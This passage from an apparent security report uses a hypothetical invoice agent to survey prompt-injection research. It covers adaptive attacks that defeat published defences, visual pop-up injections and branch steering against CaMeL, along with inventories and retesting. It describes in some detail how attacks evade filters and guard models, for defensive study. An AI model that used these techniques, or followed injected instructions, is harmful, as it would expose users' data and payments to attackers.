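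*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, used language models to attack other leading models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first try and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds, during which they saw the target's earlier responses. Part of that rise would occur without adaptation, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the attackers learned.

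*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of learning. It describes software that revises prompt injections automatically. In one test against the model Qwen3.5-27B, the attack had to make an agent collect private data and send it out. The success rate rose from 34.4% to 60.2% when the attacking model was given its full history of attempts, although the average number of revisions per target rose only from 2.45 to 2.69.

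### Proposal, feedback and revision

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks on language models as the same loop:

1. The attacker proposes one or more candidate attacks.
2. The attacker tries them on the defended system and scores the results.
3. The attacker keeps the candidates that scored best.
4. The attacker uses the results to produce better candidates, and the loop starts again.

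The attacker can be a person, a search program or a language model that trains on its own results. Scoring is the difficult step, because early attempts usually all fail, and giving each a zero doesn't show what to change. IterInject therefore sorts failures by whether the agent partly carried out, detected or ignored the attack, and briefly explains each one. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses another language model to judge whether a new attempt came closer to succeeding than the best one so far, so the attack software can learn even when both attempts failed.

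Owners have some control over this feedback. If the invoice company's rejection email named the phrase that triggered the filter, the fraudster would know what to change. A plain acknowledgement would reveal less, but it would only slow down an attacker who can buy the same filter and test attacks on it privately.

### Twelve defences against text attacks

Nasr and colleagues applied the loop to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

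| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Guard models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case on Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% on MELON |

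On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. The search software got around this by presenting the attacker's action as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the request did little to stop the model from taking it.

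Attackers succeeded more often against the defence MELON when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from instructions hidden in those results. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because some attacks happened to work only in the normal run. When the attacker knew the design, the search software found attacks designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

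Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively broke every one, while automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single program, so it doesn't mean that a typical fraudster would beat the program.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources required, so they assumed attackers had large amounts of computing power. Their attacks on guard models also used the guard's confidence score, which a company doesn't need to reveal. They still recommend guard models as one part of a defence, because these models stop some unsophisticated attacks. Even if adaptive attacks rarely succeeded against a defence, that wouldn't prove it secure, since a stronger attacker might still break it.

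Attackers do much worse against a defence they haven't practised against. On AgentDojo, IterInject raised the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% with the benchmark's own attacks to 47.8%. Chen, Chen and colleagues then appear to have added defences that IterInject had not trained against. The rate fell to 14.9% when the agent repeated the user's request after each tool call and to 18.8% when it marked off tool results with delimiters. These defences are essentially Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues beat more than 95% of the time by searching for attacks that worked on the defended agent. The two studies also used different models and cases, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

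A tool filter, which keeps untrusted content from influencing the choice of tools, cut IterInject's success rate to 0.4%. Its advantage over a guard model is that it doesn't need to recognise malicious text. But a filter can't remove a tool that the user's task requires. The invoice agent always needs its payment tool, so an attacker who only wants to change the account number in the draft might still succeed.

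Chen, Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fully achieved 5 of 9 goals, compared with 1 of 9 for a single disguised attempt. They achieved all three goals that involved leaking information, but only partly achieved the three that involved lasting changes to files. The result provides little evidence about Anthropic's models, because the researchers ran the software with MiniMax-M2.1, another company's model, and had it approve every permission request automatically.

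### Ordinary-looking pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to agents that look at web pages. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, covers computer-use agents, which see only a screenshot and click on coordinates, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

The researchers placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC. Of their six pop-ups, two asked the agent to prove it was human, two asked it to sign in, and two asked for a permission. Each button led to one of three harmful outcomes: a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page that requested access. Combining these gave 180 pages for each type of agent, or 360 in all. The button's address appeared only in the page's code, so nothing visible in the pop-up revealed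 where it led.

Zhang and colleagues recorded how far each attack got:

- **Diversion:** the agent reached the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there.
- **Compromise:** the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission, before the defence raised an alarm.

Downloads start from the pop-up itself, so they count only towards compromise.

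The non-adaptive attacker knew the website and the user's task but nothing about the defence, and used the standard pop-up. The adaptive attacker also had a description of the defence, including what it inspected, its prompts and its decision rules, but not its code or parameters. A language model could revise the pop-up's wording and the pages' backgrounds, but not the type of pop-up or the button's destination. It had up to ten rounds, counting the standard page as the first. After each round, the model received the agent's actions and the defence's response.

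The average compromise rate under adaptive attack was 91.87% across 10 defence configurations for computer-use agents and 91.99% across 11 for browser-use agents. The browser-use agents had one extra defence, a detector that reads page text.

| Defence | What it does | Browser-use agent, fixed → adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual complexity and wording | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
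| DeAction | Checks whether each action fits the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | Classifies pages as harmless or malicious | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| Average of all configurations | | 81.4% → 92.0% | 78.2% → 91.9% |

Adaptation explains only a small part of the headline figures. With no defence, the standard pop-ups compromised 89.3% of browser-use runs and 92.0% of computer-use runs, and most defences barely changed those rates. Three detectors never raised an alarm on the standard pages, so there were no alarms for revised pop-ups to evade. Revising the pop-ups still increased the compromise rate of browser-use agents protected by those detectors by five to seven percentage points, presumably because the new pop-ups were more persuasive to the agent.

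Adapting the attack made the most difference against defences that had seemed to work. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from its check on visual complexity, which the standard attack happened to trigger because its pages were sparse and had plain borders. On computer-use agents, 76.7% of runs reached the attacker's page, but SnapGuard stopped all of them before the agent interacted with it. After the attacker revised the attack, the agent interacted with the page in 83.3% of runs. SnapGuard had been detecting the pages' appearance, which the attacker could change without changing the attack's purpose.

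WARD-2B stopped every attack from an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious request, but it missed most of the new pop-ups even in their standard wording, which had not been adapted to evade it.

Retraining the detector on the new pages cut their compromise rate to 0% but made the detector far less usable. On harmless versions of the same pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. Zhang and colleagues report this detector's results on the standard pages, but not against an attacker who adapts again. DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless browser-use runs.

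These rates describe finished attacks, unlike Repeat-After-Me's headline rates, because Zhang and colleagues chose one page at the end of each search and tested it in three new runs. However, their agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that falls for most pop-ups. The study shows that several defences do little to protect a weak agent, but not how often the same pages would compromise an agent built on a leading commercial model.

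### Practising on a different model

An attacker who can't query the company's agent has to develop attacks on another model. AdaptiveVPI's successful pages also worked on two other open-weight models, with average compromise rates of 83.9% to 94.7%. But attacks developed on small open models transfer much less well to frontier models, the most capable commercial ones.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two kinds of automated attack, GCG and TAP, on 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. GCG uses a model's parameters to choose strings of tokens that look like gibberish to a person. TAP has a language model write readable injections and revise them after each response. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the best success rate was 45.2% for TAP and 24.1% for GCG. TAP's best rate on GPT-5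 was 4.7%, but at least one of four separately developed injections worked in 30% of the combinations.

Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Success rates were 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These low rates outside the Qwen family limit what an attacker can gain from a free model on a private computer.

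The limit is less certain for readable attacks, because Hofer and colleagues ran this transfer test only on GCG's strings, though they cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. But Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report that injections written by their trained attack model transfer to other model families. Repeat-After-Me's images also kept some of their effect when moved between commercial models. A possible explanation for most of these results is that attacks developed on a weak model rarely work on a strong one, while attacks that beat a strong model are more likely to work on others.

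The invoice company can't rely on the transfer gap if it uses a popular commercial model, because a fraudster can rent the same model, build an imitation of the agent and practise attacks on it. The imitation may lack the company's own instructions and safeguards, so private details of the harness still provide some protection, though MELON's results suggest this protection may be small.

Better models can also help the attacker. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini to write TAP's injections, the success rate of injections meant to work across many tasks rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. An agent that stays the same for a year may therefore become easier to attack because attackers can use a more capable model, unless that model's safety training makes it refuse to write injections.

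Different kinds of attack also succeed against more resistant models. Qwen3-4B often followed text written as if it came from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands, and the injections that worked on it looked like ordinary parts of the document. In one test, the attacker's account details appeared as payment instructions on a bill. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. Payment instructions are normal input for an invoice agent, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would probably miss this attack. Checking the account number against the company's records would be more reliable.

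### Attacks on the open web

These experiments measure how often a determined attacker succeeds. To estimate losses, an owner also needs to know how many people attempt attacks, and the best available evidence is Google's search of public web pages. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, for known prompt injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. They found pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to improve search rankings or keep agents away, and some malicious attacks.

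Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a Google post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. At that pace the number would roughly triple in a year, but two measurements can't establish a trend. The percentage also doesn't show the scale, which could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

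On the web pages Google examined, most of the people who had written instructions for AI assistants appeared to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Some pages told assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google considered this unlikely to work. The researchers didn't find these people using the advanced techniques from recent research.

That is reassuring about the pages Google could recognise, but a search for known patterns has the same weakness as a fixed test set. It would probably miss AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups, which are worded like ordinary sign-in notices, and might miss instructions inside images. Common Crawl also contains public pages rather than the private emails and invoices that are the invoice agent's main source of outside material. The scan therefore can't rule out skilled attackers who choose their targets.

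The data also ends in February 2026, before AISI's July tests, in which an agent planted instructions for other AI systems to read. Sophisticated injections no longer have to be written by skilled people. In April, Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

Crude attacks are common enough to make a cheap filter worthwhile for the invoice company. But the filter's test results are a poor basis for giving the agent more authority, because the fraudsters who would profit most from that authority have the strongest incentive to keep revising their invoices until one gets past the filter.

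## Which parts of a threat model last and which expire

Some entries in a threat model become obsolete sooner than others. The invoice agent can only draft payments, and that limit has stayed in place through every change described so far, except where the company itself removed it. The attack success rate in the same threat model has needed replacing after almost every change.

### The argument over obsolescence

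*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents break several assumptions behind existing rules for authorising actions. Its research agenda is based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society.

Many organisations require two people to approve a sensitive action because two people tend to make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may make the same ones. If two independent reviewers each miss 5% of bad payments, both miss only 0.25%, but if they always miss the same payments, the figure stays at 5%. Access systems are also designed for users with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, whereas an agent may exist for a few minutes and work across several organisations. Agents can also request approvals faster than people can consider them, which encourages people to approve without checking.

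These are arguments rather than measurements. Some contributors work for Irregular and Watertight AI, companies that could profit from the agenda's recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, argue that an agent's trust boundaries are unstable because the model decides at runtime which files, databases and services to use. They warn of "threat model drift", in which a new tool, a reworded system prompt or a new memory store makes the original analysis out of date. They are also promoting a tool they built to detect this drift.

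Christian Frichot of threatcl, which makes threat-modelling software, thinks threat models change more slowly than code. Frichot's example is a payments service whose data flow stays basically the same whether a person or an agent writes the next piece of code. This is a good argument about agents that write software, but it is weaker for the invoice agent, which carries the data itself and can gain a new data flow whenever someone connects a tool.

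The invoice agent's history supports each view for different entries in the threat model. The company still wants to protect the same money, and the intended flow still runs from an invoice to a draft to an employee. The possible flows and their success rates have changed repeatedly. Leath and Huang are right that nobody can predict which boundary the model will try to cross, but the payment system's permissions still determine where that boundary is.

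### Designs that don't depend on the model's behaviour

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. A system designed this way needs less revision when the model changes.

**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. Gekker and colleagues recommend a short-lived identity for each task instead of the user's full permissions. An agent handling one invoice, for example, might be allowed to read one supplier's record and write one draft. They also recommend keeping old versions of the permission rules so that an owner can check an action against the rules in force when it happened.

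**Separating data from control** means that material from outsiders can't choose which tools the agent uses.

**Information-flow rules** label data and restrict where it can go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a rule that keeps location data from reaching an external network unless the system anonymises it first. A sandbox, by contrast, can only control whether the agent gets the data. Because a language model mixes all its inputs, a cautious system has to treat the whole output as untrusted if any input is untrusted.

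These restrictions make agents less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who acknowledge that their patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL combines the separation of data from control with information-flow rules. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the mechanism, which would work like this for the invoice agent:

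1. An employee asks the agent to process an invoice. A privileged model reads the request, but not the invoice, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the invoice to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only the requested information, such as an account number.
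4. The interpreter stores the answer with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from the answer inherits those labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the owner inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose the invoice contains tiny text telling the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger. The quarantined model might follow that instruction, but it has no email tool and the plan has no step for sending email, so the attacker can only make the model return a wrong answer.

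*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity as keeping the agent within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. The interpreter enforces this no matter how easily the models are tricked, so the guarantee still holds when the models are replaced.

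An invoice fraudster, however, needs only a false account number, because the plan already includes drafting a payment. Only the policy in step 5 can stop this, for example by blocking any draft whose account number comes from an invoice rather than from the company's records. Someone has to write that policy correctly and control who can edit the records.

CaMeL also has to trust some of its tools. It doesn't inspect their code, so a malicious update of the kind ETUDE tested could still run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) also identifies cases where CaMeL's labels don't record that a value depends on a branch the program skipped. Someone who sees the value could then learn something about the private data that determined which branch ran.

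### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL prevents vary widely. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system. The rerun may understate CaMeL's performance because it used a rival's adaptation of the code.

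How well a defence performs depends heavily on the type of task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan after seeing new information. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, such as jobs where a website asks the agent to log in first. With the CaMeL defence, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of them. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53%, and attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent can't do the work either.

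Most invoices follow the same steps, so the invoice agent would probably lose much less than this. Better planning models also seem to reduce the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks divided among several agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to handle results it never sees.

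A company could therefore keep the same guarantee when it changes models, but would have to measure the cost again.

### Agents that work through screenshots

An agent that uses a screen normally looks at a new screenshot before each click, which CaMeL's planner must not do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by having the planner write out the possible situations in advance. The running program then queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, such as whether there is a cookie banner, and follows the matching branch. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

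The researchers tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the protected agent succeeded 28% of the time on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The paper's headline claim, that the design retains up to 57% of normal performance, uses the second figure. Using that figure assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt, and an agent working on live accounts can't always undo the others.

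Policies are also hard to apply to a screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click specifies only coordinates, and the same click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested CaMeL without policies, and showed that an attacker could use "branch steering", which means deceiving the quarantined model so that the program takes a harmful path already in the plan. In one test, a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement sent the agent to the attacker's website. Checking the page's code stopped the attack with one type of advertisement but not another. A separate attack with optimised pixels fooled both the quarantined model and a second model that checked its answers.

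CaMeL would therefore suit the invoice agent's work with scans better than its web browsing. A scan yields a few values that a policy can check. The company could replace the general browser with a tool that only opens a listed supplier's page and returns the bank details, which a policy could also check.

### Two 2026 extensions

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent included it in a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and sent the email.

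The multi-CaMeL extension gives each message two parts, an instruction that can't contain anything derived from a tool's output and separate data that the receiving planner never sees. Across five models, with 949 attack cases each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were weak by current standards, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The extension requires every agent to follow the same rules, so the invoice company could use it among its own agents but couldn't impose it on a supplier's agents.

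CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a bad plan may run for some time before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, enforces rules about a whole job. It converts the plan into a map of its possible steps and checks every path before any tool runs. The invoice company could require a lookup of the supplier's account before every payment draft. If a path broke that rule, the planner would receive the path as feedback and try again. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

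### What the standard frameworks cover

Owners often use a published framework to draw up a threat model. Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Leath and Huang consider it effective for describing what can go wrong at one component or boundary. They prefer MAESTRO for agents because it divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the surrounding ecosystem, and traces attacks across them. OWASP's agentic lists describe risks, while MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques.

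None of the four frameworks sorts threats mainly by type of input. A scan with hidden instructions could count as tampering under STRIDE, a model-layer threat under MAESTRO and prompt injection under OWASP. Even OWASP's warning about content that people can't see doesn't cover whether the invoice company's harness shrinks images or its model reads faint text.

The categories age slowly because they contain no measurements, but owners need a way to reapply them as the system changes. Leath and Huang's tool, TITO, compares the threats before and after each code change and can block a change that adds a serious one. It should detect a new chat tool. However, it scans code and concentrates on the first three MAESTRO layers, so it would probably miss an update that a model's developer released under the same name.

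### Threats listed and threats tested

A framework can also make coverage look more complete than it is. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid of seven agent system layers and four timescales: a single model call, one session, several sessions, and threats that are built into the model or have no distinct malicious input. Seven of the 28 cells contain no defence, and three of those contain documented attacks. One of the cells without a defence covers attacks that persist across sessions in the wider ecosystem, which includes MCP servers.

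Chu also found no benchmark for threats on the two longest timescales, although Wang, Tu and colleagues measured memory attacks across sessions in their OpenClaw experiments. The grid is a rough guide, because one person assigned all the papers and Chu doesn't claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper either way. Only 18 of the papers are about defences, and the search largely excluded industry reports and conference talks, so a defence may exist where the grid shows none.

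*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates the threats that researchers have described from those they have tested. From the 66 studies it reviews, it selects 22 that tested a real attack and released code, data or other materials. Other tests may exist without public materials. The 22 studies concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. They gave less attention to threats that persist, or that involve people or complex groups of agents. The review also covers 11 benchmarks, but ten come from the same 22 studies, so they add little independent evidence.

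The invoice company should therefore record whether anyone has tested each threat on its list. If nobody has tested a threat, its success term in the loss sum is unknown, not zero, and the company can use David C's worst-case limit for that entry.

### The invoice agent's expiring assumptions

The company can divide the assumptions in its threat model into two kinds. A structural assumption holds because something outside the AI model enforces it. An empirical assumption rests on a measurement, an estimate or past behaviour. When a structural assumption expires, it is usually because someone changed a permission, a connection or a piece of software, so the company can require a check before each such change. Empirical assumptions can expire while the company does nothing, for example when fraudsters find more effective wording.

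The table assumes that the company has adopted the account-number policy and now blocks tool updates until someone has reviewed them.

| Assumption | Kind | What would invalidate it | Evidence needed to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can draft payments but not send them | Structural | The company lets the agent pay small invoices or replaces the payment system | A trial payment with the agent's credentials, which the system should refuse |
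| Account numbers in drafts come from the company's records | Structural | The agent gains permission to edit those records | A test invoice with a different account number, which must not reach the draft |
| Only invoice images and suppliers' websites bring in outside material | Structural | Someone connects a chat tool, a mailbox or another agent | A current list of inputs and tools from the harness |
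| Tools run the code that the company reviewed | Structural | A tool moves to its developer's server, or someone turns off the block on updates | A match between the running code and the reviewed version |
| The agent can't read the old file server | Empirical if only the model's lack of skill prevents it; structural once the company disconnects the server | A more capable model, or a new service that both machines can reach | A connection test that includes shared services |
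| The measured attack success rate still holds | Empirical | A new model, harness, image size or kind of attack | New tests of the current system, including adaptive attacks, with enough repeats to detect a rise |
| The agent stays within its task | Empirical | A new model, a longer time limit or more tasks that it can't finish | Tests in which websites fail or supplier details conflict |
| Notes on suppliers come only from genuine invoices | Empirical | The agent saves a note from a forged invoice or a doctored web page | A recorded source for each note, and checks against the original documents |
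| The employee rejects half of the bad drafts | Empirical | A heavier workload, a new approval screen or better forgeries | Harmless false drafts mixed into the employee's normal work |
| About 100 forged invoices arrive each year | Empirical | Fraudsters find a method that pays | Recent counts, with an allowance for forgeries that nobody noticed |

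## Recording changes and testing again

Most of the assumptions in the invoice company's table expire when somebody changes part of the agent. To renew them in time, the company has to know what the agent consisted of when it was last tested and what has changed since. It then needs tests that could detect the effect of the change, and enough of them to distinguish a real rise in the attack success rate from random variation.

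### An inventory of the agent

Many software companies keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a program and their versions. An SBOM for the invoice company's agent would list the harness release in use but omit the model, the prompts and the notes on suppliers, all of which affect what the agent does. Chu proposes an agent bill of materials (ABOM) that adds them.

Many of the ABOM's entries are hashes, which are short strings computed from files. In practice, any edit to a file changes its hash. The company could store a hash of the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) and check each morning whether anyone had edited it. As with the integrity checks on tools, a new hash shows that something changed but not whether the change is harmful.

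| Part of the agent | What Chu's ABOM records | What the invoice company should add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name and version; optionally a hash of the weights | The settings sent with each request, such as the limit on reasoning |
| Prompts | A hash of the system prompt and where it came from | The full text, so that people can see what changed |
| Harness | Versions of its software packages | How it resizes, crops or compresses images; time and step limits |
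| Tools | Name, version, hash, signature and date of last review | A separate hash of each description the model reads |
| Permissions | What each tool may read, write or run | The limits that the payment system itself enforces |
| Memory | An optional hash of the starting contents | Dated copies, with a source for each note |
| Accepted input types | Nothing | Which files, images, sound and video can reach the model, and through which tool |

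The last two rows matter most for a multimodal agent with memory. The invoice agent writes notes every day, so a hash of its starting memory is out of date after the first invoice. If a harness update began passing voice messages to the model, the ABOM would show a new package version but not that the model now receives audio.

A company can't compute a hash of a commercial model's private weights. Chu proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to one version of its service, but the company would have to take the certificate on trust. For tools, the ABOM accepts a hash of either the program or its manifest, a file that describes it. The manifest's hash could stay the same after a malicious update like those Kan and colleagues tested, which changed only the code.

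The ABOM is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Chu lists a machine-readable schema with a validator and 12 unit tests in the abstract, but says in the main text that the paper presents no tooling prototype. A company could start more simply by having its harness write out the inventory at every launch and compare it with the last approved copy. Each test result should include the inventory's date, because a result such as "1%" means little unless people know which agent it describes.

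### Pinning the model version

Providers often offer a model under a general name, which refers to the current version, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed version. Using the dated name, called version pinning, lets the company choose when the model changes and test the replacement first. However, the company also waits longer for any security improvements.

Researchers don't always pin their models either. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the files and program output an agent reads during software tasks. It lists exact revisions for its seven open-weight models, but of its 12 commercial models, it lists only two under dated versions and nine as "latest", so anyone who repeats the benchmark next year may be testing different models.

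A pinned version doesn't stay available forever. Claude 3 Haiku became unavailable before Nguyen and colleagues could run it without attacks, so they had no baseline for its ordinary work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, lost two of its ten chosen models because the hosting company changed its offerings shortly after they were selected.

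A model name that includes a date also doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same. The provider could keep the name while changing the filters around the model or running it at lower numerical precision to save money.

### Detecting an unannounced change

The company can look for such changes by comparing the model's answers over time. A single different answer is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Nguyen and colleagues set the models' randomness setting to zero and recorded their random seeds, but they warn that commercial services may still return different outputs. When they had a language model judge the same 388 runs twice, its two judgments matched for only 90.2% of the runs.

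The company should therefore compare many answers at once:

1. During the security tests, it sends a fixed set of harmless prompts to the model, many times each, and stores the answers.
2. Later, it sends the same prompts again with the same settings.
3. It measures how far apart the two collections are, for example by how often each answer occurs.
4. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups of the original sizes and measures the difference again, thousands of times. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

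A permutation test estimates how often a difference between two sets of results would arise by chance. Suppose the model classifies an ambiguous receipt as "travel" in 60 of 100 tries in March and in 40 of 100 in June. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. A company that tested every day and raised an alarm at the usual 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year. At 0.1%, it would get about one every three years, but it would need more answers to notice a small change.

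The test shows whether the answers have changed, but not whether the agent has become less secure. It can also miss a change that affects only types of input missing from the prompts. The invoice company's prompts should therefore include scans, a request the model normally refuses, and a document with a harmless hidden instruction. Sending each prompt directly to the model and again through the harness would help show whether the model or the harness had changed.

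### Which change calls for which test

Running every test after every edit would be slow, but testing only the part that changed would miss the edit's effects on the rest of the agent. The table shows a reasonable compromise for the invoice company. The three-month interval in the last row is a judgement, and a company that attackers often target should choose a shorter one.

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
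| New model version, or an alarm from the comparison of answers | The full regression suite, fresh adaptive attacks, and tasks in which the agent gets stuck |
| Edited system prompt | The full regression suite and a set of ordinary invoices |
| Harness update | A check of the exact images the model receives, then the full regression suite |
| New tool or input type | Every attack path that includes it, with fresh attacks in that type of input |
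| New code in an existing tool | A review and an isolated run of the code; agent tests too if the description or output changed |
| Wider permissions | An attempt to exceed the new limit, and adaptive attacks aimed at the new action |
| Many new notes in memory | The regression suite on a copy of the agent with its current notes |
| No known change for three months | Fresh adaptive attacks |

Even a small prompt edit can warrant a full round of tests, because it can matter as much as a new model. Nguyen and colleagues added instructions to follow only the user's original request, with a reminder after every tool result. On tasks and attacks chosen because the attacks often succeeded, the average attack success rate over five models fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The share of tasks completed rose by 42 percentage points on one model and fell by 17 on another. Having the models paraphrase everything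 they read also cut the average attack success rate, but raised the rate on two of the five models.

Changing the harness can also have a large effect. The same researchers took 456 attacks that had worked in a simple harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI with the same models. Only 102 (22%) still worked. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because each attack was selected after succeeding in a single run. The researchers also didn't replay the attacks that had failed in the simple harness, some of which might have worked in the other two.

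A defence needs new tests when it moves to another harness, even if its design is sound. Nguyen and colleagues adapted CaMeL's central idea for an agent that types commands, by checking each command against rules derived only from the user's request. They left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, and this partial version produced no measurable drop in attack success across five models. The result doesn't contradict the full design's guarantee, but a company that installed a "CaMeL-style" defence without testing it could have overestimated its protection.

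*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists having no way to return to an earlier version as one of the weaknesses of deployed systems. The invoice company should keep its last approved configuration ready in case the new one fails these tests.

### Fixed tests and fresh attacks

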